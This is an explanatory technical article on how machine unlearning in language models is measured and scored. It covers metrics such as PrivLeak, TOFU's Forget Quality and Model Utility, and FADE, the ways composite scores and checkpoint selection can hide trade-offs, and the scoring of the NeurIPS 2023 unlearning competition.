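# Combining and reporting several unlearning metrics without hiding trade-offs

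## What unlearning metrics measure and how several numbers become one

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data, or of a chosen body of knowledge, from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, authors have objected to models that recite their books, and developers may want a model to lose hazardous knowledge about biology or cyberattacks. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the field back to work on exact unlearning, which aimed for a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining from scratch achieves this trivially, but it is too expensive for a large language model (LLM) with billions of parameters, so most current methods are approximate and adjust the finished model instead. These adjustments are not guaranteed to work,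 so their effects have to be measured.

The forget set is the data or knowledge that the model should lose, and the retain set is the data whose influence it should keep. The retrained model, which is trained without the forget set, is the reference for ideal unlearning. Benchmarks can feasibly train one because they introduce the forget set late, in a short extra round of training. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with a 7-billion-parameter model that predates a collection of BBC news articles. It trains one copy on the forget and retain articles together and a second copy on the retain articles only. The first copy is the original model, from which each method tries to remove the forget set, and the second is the retrained model.

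### The methods under comparison

Most comparisons use the same few methods as baselines. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) collects the common ones in a single software framework and presents their objectives side by side.

| Method | What it does to the forget set | What protects the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Runs training backwards, so that the forget text becomes less likely | Nothing |
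| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | The same | Ordinary training on the retain set at the same time |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Lowers the likelihood of the forget text relative to the original model, with a push that weakens as the likelihood falls | Usually a retain term |
| SimNPO | Works like NPO, but without the comparison to the original model and with a correction for text length | A retain term |
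| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes the model's internal representations of forget text towards a fixed random vector | Keeps representations of retain text near the original ones |

The experimenter sets the retain term's weight, and a higher weight generally preserves more utility but weakens forgetting. The same name can also refer to different methods. NPO in OpenUnlearning includes a retain term, while plain NPO in MUSE has none, and the two behave very differently.

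### Forgetting, retained utility and privacy

Forgetting metrics measure how much of the forget set the model can still reproduce. Some measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the true text, usually with ROUGE. Exact memorization is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly given everything before them. Extraction strength (ES) is higher when the model needs a shorter prefix of a text to reproduce the rest. If the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer are enough, ES is 0.75. All of these metrics rise with memorization, so subtracting them from 1 gives forgetting scores, where higher is better.

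Retained utility is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. Evaluators can measure it with questions about the retain set or with a general test such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. The TOFU benchmark, which uses invented authors, averages nine such scores.

Privacy is the odd one out. A membership inference attack (MIA) tests whether an observer can tell from a model's behaviour that given data was in its training set. The attacker computes a statistic, such as the model's loss on a text, for forget-set examples and for comparable texts the model never saw, and tries to separate the two groups. The usual summary is the AUC: 0.5 means that the attacker does no better than a coin flip, and values near 0 or near 1 both mean that the groups come apart. Shi and colleagues turn this into a score relative to the retrained model:

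PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

A large negative value means that the forget set is still familiar to the model. A large positive value means over-unlearning, where the method has pushed the model past the behaviour of the retrained model and made the forget set less familiar than text the model was never trained on. This also reveals which text was in the forget set.

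MUSE reports six properties side by side without combining them: verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization, privacy leakage, utility, and how well the method works with larger forget sets and with successive requests. Some of its results for the news articles, in percent, are as follows.

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget set (lower is better) | Knowledge of forget set (lower is better) | PrivLeak (0 is best) | Knowledge of retain set (higher is better) |
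|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO, no retain term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on retain data | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Who's Harry Potter (WHP) | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

WHP, named after its first application, trains a second model even harder on the forget set and steers the original model's word choices away from the second model's. The gradient ascent row shows perfect scores on both kinds of forgetting and a privacy score just outside the benchmark's band of plus or minus 5, but the resulting model answers no questions on any topic.

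### When higher is better and when it is not

The retrained model in that table still scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never read, because it can guess and some of its answers share words with the correct ones by chance. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives a similar example at the token level. A model that no longer predicts "florist", "game" and "developer" in a nine-token answer about two parents' occupations still predicts the other six tokens, including words like "was" and "a", so its exact memorization is 6/9, or 0.67. Ideal unlearning therefore scores below 1 on forgetting, and any rule that rewards forgetting without limit will rank gradient ascent above the retrained model on that measure.

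The target for forget-set error depends on the purpose of unlearning. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, argue that forgetting has no single definition. To remove a bias, they want the highest possible error on the forget set, because the model should never reproduce those labels. If the aim is to protect a user's privacy, they want an error only as high as the retrained model's. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) makes the same distinction. It treats an attack score of 0.5 as the best result for privacy and maximal forget error as the goal for removing bias. Work on privacy often measures distance from the retrained model directly. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), for instance, reports each method's gap from the retrained model in forget-set accuracy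 and in the attacker's success rate, and counts smaller gaps as better.

In some settings, the target is known without retraining. A model that has lost the hazardous knowledge behind a four-option test should score about 25%, the same as random guessing. Shkabrii and colleagues use such chance levels as targets where they exist and a retrained model elsewhere.

Kurmanji and colleagues relay two objections from critics of using the retrained model as the reference. First, training on two non-overlapping datasets can lead to nearly identical weights, so matching the retrained model's weights does not prove that the data is gone. Second, retraining with other settings gives a different model, so a method may lose points for failing to match one particular reference. The second objection applies to any metric that scores distance from a retrained model, but it is a reason to retrain more than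 once rather than to go back to rewarding unlimited forgetting.

### Six rules for combining two scores

A table with four columns rarely shows a clear winner, so authors who want one compute a composite score. Of two invented models, the balanced one has a forgetting score F of 0.60 and a retained utility U of 0.60, and the lopsided one has F = 0.95 and U = 0.40. In the row for the difference, 1 − F represents the forget-set knowledge that remains.

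| Rule | Formula | Balanced | Lopsided | Higher | Utility at which the lopsided model ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (F + U) / 2 | 0.600 | 0.675 | Lopsided | 0.25 |
| Difference | U − (1 − F) | 0.200 | 0.350 | Lopsided | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | √(F × U) | 0.600 | 0.616 | Lopsided | 0.38 |
| Product | F × U | 0.360 | 0.380 | Lopsided | 0.38 |
| Harmonic mean | 2FU / (F + U) | 0.600 | 0.563 | Balanced | 0.44 |
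| Minimum | min(F, U) | 0.600 | 0.400 | Balanced | 0.60 |

The ranking of the two models reverses between the product and the harmonic mean. The last column shows how low the lopsided model's utility could fall under each rule, with forgetting at 0.95, before it tied with the balanced model. Under the arithmetic mean, utility could fall to 0.25. Under the minimum, the lopsided model's high forgetting score has no effect on the result once utility is the lower number.

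The difference and the arithmetic mean always give the same ranking, because the difference equals twice the mean minus one. The product and the geometric mean also give the same ranking as each other, because the product of two scores is the square of their geometric mean. However, the product can look alarmingly low as the number of metrics grows. For example, three scores of 0.80 have a product of 0.51 and a geometric mean of 0.80.

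With *n* scores, the arithmetic mean is their sum divided by *n*, the geometric mean is the *n*-th root of their product, and the harmonic mean is *n* divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If one score is zero, the geometric mean, the product and the minimum are all zero, and so is the harmonic mean by the usual convention, but the arithmetic mean loses only that score's contribution. *AI Engram* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of memorization, utility and privacy scores. The model before unlearning scores 0, 1 and 0.004 on these, so its overall score is 0, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.33.

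The harmonic mean is popular for this reason, but authors sometimes overstate how severely it penalizes a weak score. It can exceed the smaller of two scores, as it does for the lopsided model above, which has a smaller score of 0.40 and a harmonic mean of 0.563. *Cascade* (2026) uses it to combine forgetting and utility and justifies the choice by incorrectly saying that it cannot exceed the smaller of the two. The upper limit for *n* metrics is *n* times the smallest score, so a weak result can be harder to notice when more metrics are combined.

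Grouping also affects how much each metric counts. Dorna and colleagues use four memorization metrics, four privacy metrics and two utility metrics. They take a harmonic mean within each family and then across the three families, which gives utility the same weight as memorization and privacy. A flat arithmetic mean over all ten metrics would give utility a weight of one fifth.

### Scaling comes before combining

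A score of 0.5 on one metric is seldom comparable to 0.5 on another, but all of these rules treat the two as comparable. There are three common ways to correct for this.

One option is to divide a model's utility score by the original model's, which gives the fraction of utility preserved. Dorna and colleagues do this for TOFU utility. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) instead reports the percentage lost, and even the model retrained without a tenth of the authors loses 1.1%. The fraction preserved can exceed 100% when a method trains on data that resembles the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues found this for NPO on TOFU, and they cap the fraction at 100%.

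The MUSE news figures show how much difference this repair can make. The raw forgetting score is one minus knowledge of the forget set, and the raw utility is knowledge of the retain set. The scaled versions use each knowledge figure divided by the original model's corresponding figure.

| Model | Arithmetic, raw | Harmonic, raw | Arithmetic, scaled | Harmonic, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
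| Gradient ascent | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| NPO, kept close to the original | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| WHP | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Among all eight methods in MUSE, WHP ranks first on the raw arithmetic mean but fifth on the raw harmonic mean, where the constrained version of NPO leads. After scaling, WHP also leads the harmonic mean. The ranking changes because the original model has a raw forgetting score of 0.36 before any unlearning, since it cannot answer every question. Any method that barely changes the model gets about the same raw forgetting score. The scaled arithmetic mean gives an unchanged model and a destroyed model the same score. None of the four columns includes privacy, on which WHP and the constrained NPO both fail badly, in opposite directions.

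A second fix subtracts the level of chance. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, rescale accuracy R on a four-option test to (R − 0.25) / 0.75 and set negative values to zero, so an accuracy of 0.25 counts as 0. They correct the hazardous-knowledge score in a similar way and multiply forgetting by utility. The product is zero whenever utility is at chance, as it should be. But models score between 0.27 and 0.30 before any unlearning, because they already get some hazardous questions wrong. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 55% on those questions and 62.5% on the general test would have a forgetting score of 0.6 and a utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.30. On Mistral-7B, one of their four models, the best method reaches 0.43, up from 0.28 before unlearning, so readers who take zero as the baseline will overrate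 it.

The third repair rescales each metric so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. A method's score then depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method P has forgetting 0.80 and utility 0.52, method Q has 0.60 and 0.60, and utilities in the table range from 0.50 to 0.60. Rescaled utility is 0.20 for P and 1 for Q, and if forgetting is not rescaled, the geometric means are 0.40 and 0.77. Now add a collapsed method with zero utility. P's rescaled utility rises to 0.87 and its geometric mean to 0.83, so it overtakes Q, although neither method has changed. Fixed reference points, such as chance or the original model, avoid this.

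In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce a composite index of utility and privacy as a complement to the separate measurements, not a replacement.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

There is a way to compare models that needs no weights at all. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Add two more invented models to the earlier pair, so that the points (forgetting, utility) are:

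- balanced (0.60, 0.60)
- lopsided (0.95, 0.40)
- timid (0.30, 0.90)
- weak (0.55, 0.50)

The balanced model dominates the weak one, which is the only case of dominance here. The lopsided model, for example, forgets more than the weak one but has less utility. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other available result dominates, here the first three. None of the six rules can rank a dominated model above the one that dominates it, though the two can tie, so disagreements over which rule to use are about how to order the models on the frontier.

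*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) publishes such a frontier for a small language model on TOFU. Each point pairs the percentage of forget-set content that still leaks with perplexity on the retain set, which measures how badly the model predicts text and is at best 1. Lower is better on both. The frontier runs from DPO (99.88, 1.24) through SELU (92.88, 1.29) and the paper's own method (46.83, 3.27) to GRU (38.13, 79.11). DPO has forgotten almost nothing and GRU has nearly lost the ability to predict retained text, but both are on the frontier because no other method beats either of them on both measures. The paper also reports the comparison with a cap of 10 on perplexity, which removes GRU. This cap is a utility floor, a minimum retained utility that a model must meet regardless of its other scores. The paper describes its cap as an operational guardrail, not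 a universal cutoff.

Dominance compares models on the metrics as given, whether or not those metrics are good. In the MUSE table, gradient ascent dominates plain NPO because the two tie at zero on three columns and gradient ascent has the better PrivLeak, but neither model is useful. When a metric should match the retrained model's value, the comparison has to use the distance from that value, or over-unlearning will count as an advantage.

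### Every reported row is a choice

In practice a method never gives just one point, although we have treated it that way so far. Unlearning changes a model gradually, and the experimenter can save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after every epoch (a pass through the data). Early checkpoints tend to have forgotten little, and late ones may have lost too much. The selection rule is the stated procedure for choosing which configuration and checkpoint to report.

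Shi and colleagues stop most of their methods at the first epoch where utility falls below the retrained model's, or at the tenth if it never does. On the news articles, the original model starts only 0.2 points above the retrained model, so the rule can end a run almost at once. On their second dataset, the Harry Potter books, the retrained model has a utility of 74.5 and the original 66.9, so the condition already holds at the first epoch unless unlearning raises utility. Kurmanji and colleagues choose a checkpoint by privacy instead. They save one each epoch and, after the last, measure the final model's error on held-out examples that resemble the forget set. They then go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. The held-out error replaces the retrained model as the reference, so they do not have to train one.

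One method can produce many different results depending on its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. *ShadowBench* (2026) tries five learning rates for up to three epochs, which makes as many as 15 checkpoints per method, and discards those that still produce the forgotten answer or have a perplexity above 100. Dorna and colleagues give each method 27 trials. A method with a larger tuning budget, meaning more trials, has more chances to get a good result, sometimes because of noise in the scores. Composite scores can also be used to choose configurations. Dorna and colleagues choose each method's configuration by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, and leave out privacy because a developer would not normally have a retrained model to measure it against.

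Papers can instead show more than one point per method. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) plots each method as a curve over intervention strength, averaged over five complete runs with different random seeds. Shkabrii and colleagues plot a frontier for each method, using about 2,400 settings in total, and summarize each frontier by the area under it. Their search took roughly 2,000 hours of computing on H100 processors.

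## The TOFU benchmark: a p-value, a harmonic mean and a choice of epoch

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, scores each unlearned model on two metrics, Forget Quality and Model Utility. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) plot one against the other after every epoch instead of merging them, so the trade-off between forgetting and utility stays visible. But each score summarizes many measurements, which hides some of the trade-offs among them.

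### Two hundred invented authors

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance, because a simpler prompt produced mostly authors who were born in the 1970s and whose book titles often included "tides" or "shadows". Because the authors are fictional, a base model can learn about them only through fine-tuning on the profiles. The retrained model is the same base model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

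TOFU's three splits require a model to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors and 40, 200 or 400 questions. Three more question sets test knowledge the model should keep. In order of increasing distance from the forget set, they cover the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The original experiments used two base models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5.

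### From a single question to Forget Quality

The calculation starts with one question at a time. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form. Where the paraphrase gives an author's main genre as historical fiction, for instance, a wrong answer gives romance. The model assigns a probability to each answer, and an adjustment for length (the *n*-th root, for an answer of *n* tokens) keeps long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. The Truth Ratio is then:

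Truth Ratio = average adjusted probability of the five wrong answers / adjusted probability of the paraphrased correct answer

If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.2 and the paraphrased correct answer has a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 and the model still assigns more probability to the correct answer. A ratio around 1 means the probabilities are about equal. TOFU uses a paraphrase instead of the original answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. The paraphrase can also expose a model that no longer reproduces the sentence but still assigns more probability to the fact in it than to the wrong answers.

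The retrained model's Truth Ratios are the target. A two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the two models' ratios over the whole forget set. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each model's ratios at or below that value. The largest gap between the two shares is the distance D. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.7, but only 45% of the retrained model's are, the gap at that point is 0.15. Maini and colleagues chose this test over a t-test, which compares only averages. They chose the Truth Ratio over raw probability because two retrained models with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer.

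The last step turns D into a p-value, called Forget Quality. It is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Higher is better, and authors usually count anything above 0.05 as a pass.

### The same distance, three different scores

A p-value depends on the size of the difference and the sample size. When both models answer *n* questions, the formula in TOFU's appendix simplifies to p ≈ 2 × exp(−*n* × D²). The full asymptotic formula adds smaller terms that matter only when p is large, and the table includes them.

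| Split | Questions | Forget Quality at D = 0.15 | D at which Forget Quality is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

A model at a distance of 0.15 passes easily on the 1% split and fails on the other two. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* attributes most methods' high scores on the 1% split to the task being easier and needing less unlearning pressure. That may be part of the reason, but the test also allows about three times the distance on that split.

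The model before unlearning shows the same effect. In the checks by Maini and colleagues, its p-value against the retrained model is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the 1% split, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the 5% split and 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split. Solving the formula for D gives distances of roughly 0.45, 0.41 and 0.33, so the p-value falls by 15 orders of magnitude even though the models get closer together. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall for a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.01 to 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁹.

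Small samples also make the score coarse. With 40 questions, D can only be a multiple of 1/40, which leaves few possible p-values. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, four of the eight methods tie at about 0.92 on the 1% split for Llama-3.2-1B.

A high p-value means that the test found too little evidence of a difference between two models, not that they are equal. This can happen because there is no difference or because there are too few questions. The models may also differ in ways that the Truth Ratio does not capture. For example, Rezaei and colleagues report that RMU has a Forget Quality of 0.94, close to the maximum, on the 10% split, where the sample is largest. But when they asked GPT-4o which of several candidate answers was most similar to the unlearned model's answer, it picked the retrained model's answer on only 10% of the questions. RMU often refuses to answer questions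 about the forgotten authors, whereas a retrained model would guess.

### The case for the test

The best evidence for Forget Quality comes from models whose training history is known. Maini and colleagues compared three retrained models, fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors, on forget-set questions that none of them had seen. As expected, the test found no difference between them, with p-values from 0.77 to 0.99. When they compared the retrained models with a model fine-tuned on everything, the test correctly found a difference on the forget set, where all p-values were below 0.001, and none on the retain set, where they were between 0.90 and 0.99.

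Two of these checks contradicted the predictions of Maini and colleagues, although they say that all their expectations were confirmed. They expected the base model, which had never seen any of the invented authors, to be indistinguishable from a retrained model on the forget set. Its p-value was 0.165 on 40 questions, 0.030 on 200 and 0.003 on 400. The base model has never learned TOFU's style of answer, so a real difference is plausible, and the expectation may be wrong rather than the test. They also expected a model with random weights to get high p-values, but it got very low ones.

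The random model's low score is reassuring, because Maini and colleagues worried that a model producing gibberish might pass by giving right and wrong answers similar probabilities. But some broken models do pass. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports an RMU model with a Forget Quality of 0.53 on the 5% split and a Model Utility of zero. The zero utility shows that the model is broken, as Maini and colleagues said it would in such cases.

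Forget Quality can also reveal a failure that barely shows in other metrics. Rezaei and colleagues propose MSA, a method that trains an earlier checkpoint on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change from the final model. In one experiment, they compared three starting checkpoints, one of which had already been trained on the forget set. The three resulting models had similar word overlap with the forgotten answers (0.33 to 0.36) and extraction strength (0.06 to 0.08), but Forget Quality was 0.42 and 0.70 for the two clean checkpoints and 10⁻⁹ for the contaminated one.

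### Nine numbers in one

Model Utility combines three measurements on each of the three question sets outside the forget set. The measurements are the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between that answer and the model's answer (ROUGE), and a version of the Truth Ratio reversed so that higher is better. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of these nine numbers to penalize a very low one. For example, eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 9 / (8/0.6 + 1/0.1) = 0.39 and an arithmetic mean of 0.54.

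A reader who sees only the 0.39 cannot tell that one ability has collapsed, because nine scores of 0.39 would give the same result. A collapse on a different question set could also give 0.39, so the reader cannot tell which ability was lost. This matters to users, since losing the ability to discuss real authors is a very different problem from losing the invented authors the model was meant to retain.

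Block and colleagues publish all nine components, so readers can see what the mean hides. These are their averages for Llama 3.1 8B before unlearning and after NPO on the 5% split.

| Component | Before unlearning | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set: probability | 0.991 | 0.779 |
| Retain set: ROUGE | 0.995 | 0.590 |
| Retain set: Truth Ratio score | 0.531 | 0.507 |
| Real authors: probability | 0.409 | 0.504 |
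| Real authors: ROUGE | 0.949 | 0.751 |
| Real authors: Truth Ratio score | 0.514 | 0.638 |
| World facts: probability | 0.479 | 0.547 |
| World facts: ROUGE | 0.905 | 0.846 |
| World facts: Truth Ratio score | 0.625 | 0.719 |
| **Model Utility** | **0.637** | **0.631** |

Model Utility hardly changes, although the model has lost two fifths of its word overlap on the retain set. The harmonic mean is calculated from the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so a change in a low score affects it more than an equal change in a high one. The fall in retain-set ROUGE from 0.995 to 0.590 adds 0.69 to that sum. The much smaller rise in real-author probability, from 0.409 to 0.504, subtracts 0.46, and the other gains offset most of the rest. This sensitivity to low scores prevents high scores from masking a very low one, but it also lets small improvements in weak scores offset large losses in strong ones.

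Block and colleagues call Model Utility unreliable because it can exceed the original model's value without any improvement in the text. For example, one method reaches 0.697 on the 10% split. They prefer the harmonic mean of the three ROUGE scores, which falls from 0.948 to 0.713 for NPO. This choice also helps their own method, which flattens the model's probabilities by design. On the 5% split, their method scores lower than SimNPO on Model Utility (0.612 vs. 0.653) but higher on the ROUGE mean (0.900 vs. 0.786). The nine components of Model Utility still support their criticism, and readers can check this because the paper reports them.

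Papers also do not always compute Model Utility from the same nine numbers. Rezaei and colleagues use only real authors and world facts, so a drop in performance on the retain set cannot affect their score. They measure retain-set performance separately with the GPT-4o judge.

### How the numbers move over the epochs

Maini and colleagues ran four methods for five epochs each: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and preference optimization. KL minimization combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Preference optimization trains the model to answer forget-set questions with phrases like "I'm not sure".

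On the 1% split, the paths are nearly vertical because utility barely changes while Forget Quality rises. Even so, Forget Quality stays below 0.001 for every Phi-1.5 model and never exceeds 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. The very short runs may explain part of this, since 40 questions in batches of 32 allow at most ten updates over five epochs. Maini and colleagues therefore extended the Phi-1.5 runs on this split to ten epochs, but no method reached a Forget Quality of 0.05. They did not report longer runs for the larger splits, so this result is only weak evidence about longer training in general.

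On the 5% split, several final checkpoints have high Forget Quality but low utility. On both larger splits, all four methods lose a lot of utility on Phi-1.5, and some models start to produce gibberish after only two epochs. Gradient ascent mostly moves towards more forgetting and less utility. On Llama-2-7B, preference optimization and gradient difference lose utility sharply at first while Forget Quality improves, then recover utility while Forget Quality decays.

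Because of these paths, the choice of epoch can change the comparison. Consider two invented methods, with Forget Quality first and Model Utility second.

| Method | Epoch 2 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.001, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.35 |
| Zigzag | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.50 |

If everyone reports the final epoch, the steady method forgets better and the zigzag method keeps more utility. Both rankings reverse if everyone reports the epoch with the highest Forget Quality. Reporting the final epoch gives each method a single attempt, but it favours whichever method happens to suit that length of training. Reporting the best epoch removes that dependence on training length, but the reported Forget Quality tends to be too high because it is the maximum of several noisy scores.

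Later papers make this choice differently, and their results for RMU differ widely. Block and colleagues prioritise Forget Quality when they tune, because a rule that favours utility could return the original model. They run their baselines for between 5 and 20 epochs. On the 10% split with Llama 3.1 8B, their RMU model has a retain-set ROUGE of 0.07 and a Model Utility of zero. Rezaei and colleagues evaluate every epoch on held-out questions and choose by a composite that gives extra weight to utility and leaves out Forget Quality. With the instruction-tuned version of the same model, their RMU model has a utility of 0.59, against 0.60 for the retrained model, and the best retention of any method. These results would lead readers to opposite conclusions about how much RMU damages the model, but the two papers also tried different settings, so the selection rule may not be the only cause.

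A composite can also pick a model that has forgotten nothing. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* selects the configuration with the lowest product of −log₁₀(Forget Quality) and the percentage of utility lost. The paper justifies the product as a penalty for doing badly on either measure, which is true when higher scores are better. Here both factors are losses, so a zero in one cancels the other, and an unchanged model scores zero because it has lost no utility. The paper excludes models whose first factor is above 12, but on the 1% split even the original model is far below that limit. For Llama-2-7B on this split, the method with the best composite (−0.81) applies the forgetting loss only to nouns. Its Forget Quality is about 0.001, the same as before unlearning, and its PrivLeak is still −100. It scores best because its utility rose by 0.3%, which makes the product negative.

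### Similar Truth Ratios, different answers

Forget Quality compares the two models on answers that GPT-4 wrote in advance, which neither model may ever produce. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by using gradient ascent to unlearn the 1% split from Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of Forget Quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet in their examples the model still recited the answers it was meant to forget word for word. When they replaced GPT-4's paraphrases with the original answers in the same calculation, the score fell to −31.05.

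The example is a little less damaging to Forget Quality than it looks, because the model still clearly fails the 0.05 threshold with a logarithm of −5.03. The exact sizes are also doubtful, because Cho and colleagues describe the logarithms as base 10, and no p-value on 40 questions can be as low as 10⁻³¹. The experiment does establish that Forget Quality can improve a lot without any visible forgetting, and that the result depends heavily on the wording of the reference answer.

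Their alternative, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), has each model write its own answers. They sample 100 answers per question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned model, and ask how much less likely each answer is under the other model:

FADE = average of log(P_retrained / P_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(P_unlearned / P_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

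A FADE score of zero means the two models give the same answers with the same probabilities, and the score has no upper limit. Models retrained with different seeds also differ slightly, so Cho and colleagues measure FADE between them and use that value as the realistic target.

They tested five methods on all three splits for five epochs with three seeds. No method came near the target. NPO and DPO levelled off well above it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away with more training. In the same runs, Forget Quality improved significantly on the 1% split. On the 10% split, IHL, which shifts probability from the correct token to its most likely alternatives, came close to the ideal on both Forget Quality and Model Utility.

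The answers explain the gap. When asked for the profession of one invented author's father, a retrained model makes guesses such as videographer, dermatologist and accountant. Other retrained models also give these guesses reasonable probability, but the unlearned models give them almost none. Instead, gradient ascent repeats the word "narratives", DPO often declines to answer, and IHL repeats "the". As the IHL result shows, Model Utility cannot be relied on to expose gibberish. It does so when the whole model breaks down, as RMU did above, but it contains no forget-set questions, so it misses gibberish that is limited to the forgotten authors.

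Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators unlearning a painter's style. For Monet, two methods reached 99% and 100% on the usual measure, the share of images that a classifier no longer recognizes as being in that style. But FADE rose from 84 before unlearning to 335 and 181, compared with 0.27 between two retrained models.

A few answers to which one model assigns almost no probability can dominate the FADE score, because the logarithms of very small probabilities are very large in magnitude. FADE also counts a polite refusal as a failure, although a developer who only wants the information gone may prefer a refusal. Like Forget Quality, it needs a retrained model.

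Rezaei and colleagues kept Forget Quality but moved most of its results to an appendix because they found it "highly sensitive", often with values too low to compare easily. Their figures support this. One version of MSA on Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.92, 0.004 and 0.28 on the 1%, 5% and 10% splits, while the share of its answers that match the retrained model's is 35%, 43% and 44%. RMU scores 0.94 on the 10% split with this model but 0.03 with Llama-3.1-8B, although the GPT-4o judge rates the two RMU models almost identically. MSA has the highest Forget Quality of any method on the larger model, at 0.64, so the move does not simply hide bad results for MSA.

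## The NeurIPS unlearning competition: products, ratios and average gaps

TOFU compares one unlearned model with one retrained model over many questions, and it keeps forgetting and utility separate. The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, instead compared hundreds of models on one example at a time. Its organisers multiplied the forgetting and utility results into a single score because a contest has to rank its entrants. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules and re-examines the leading entries.

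### The task and the final score

The competition ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions. Each team had to make a classifier forget certain people, as if they had asked for their data to be deleted. The classifier sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups, and the forget set held every training photograph of these people, about 2% of the total.

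Teams submitted code and never saw the photographs or the models. The organisers kept some details of the scoring secret so that nobody could tailor a method to them. A public leaderboard showed scores during the contest, and the final ranking used a new split of the data into forget and retain sets.

Every method had to finish within roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes. This limit is pass or fail, so a method that needs 2% of the retraining time gets no credit over one that needs 19%. Methods within the limit received this score:

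Final score = F × (retain accuracy of unlearned model / retain accuracy of retrained model) × (test accuracy of unlearned model / test accuracy of retrained model)

F is forgetting quality, where higher is better. The accuracies are averages over many trained models.

### Estimating forgetting quality from hundreds of models

Two training runs with different random seeds give slightly different models, so the organisers compared groups of models. They produced 512 retrained models and ran each submission 512 times on one original model. For each photograph in the forget set, they recorded each of the 1,024 models' confidence in the correct age group, on a log-odds scale.

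They then looked for a simple rule that could tell the two groups apart from this one number. Some rules used a single threshold, and others used two thresholds and checked whether the number fell between them. Each rule has a false positive rate (FPR), the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones, and a false negative rate (FNR), the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. Both rates go into a formula from differential privacy, a formal standard that limits how much one person's data can affect a result:

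ε = the larger of log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

Here δ is a small constant. The organisers kept the largest ε that any rule achieved, because unlearning should withstand the strongest attack. The photograph then received 2 / 2ⁿ points, where *n* is ε divided by 0.5 and rounded down. F is the average of these points over the forget set. The following table gives the points for rules whose two error rates are equal, with δ close to zero.

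| Both error rates | ε | *n* | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 9 | 0.004 |

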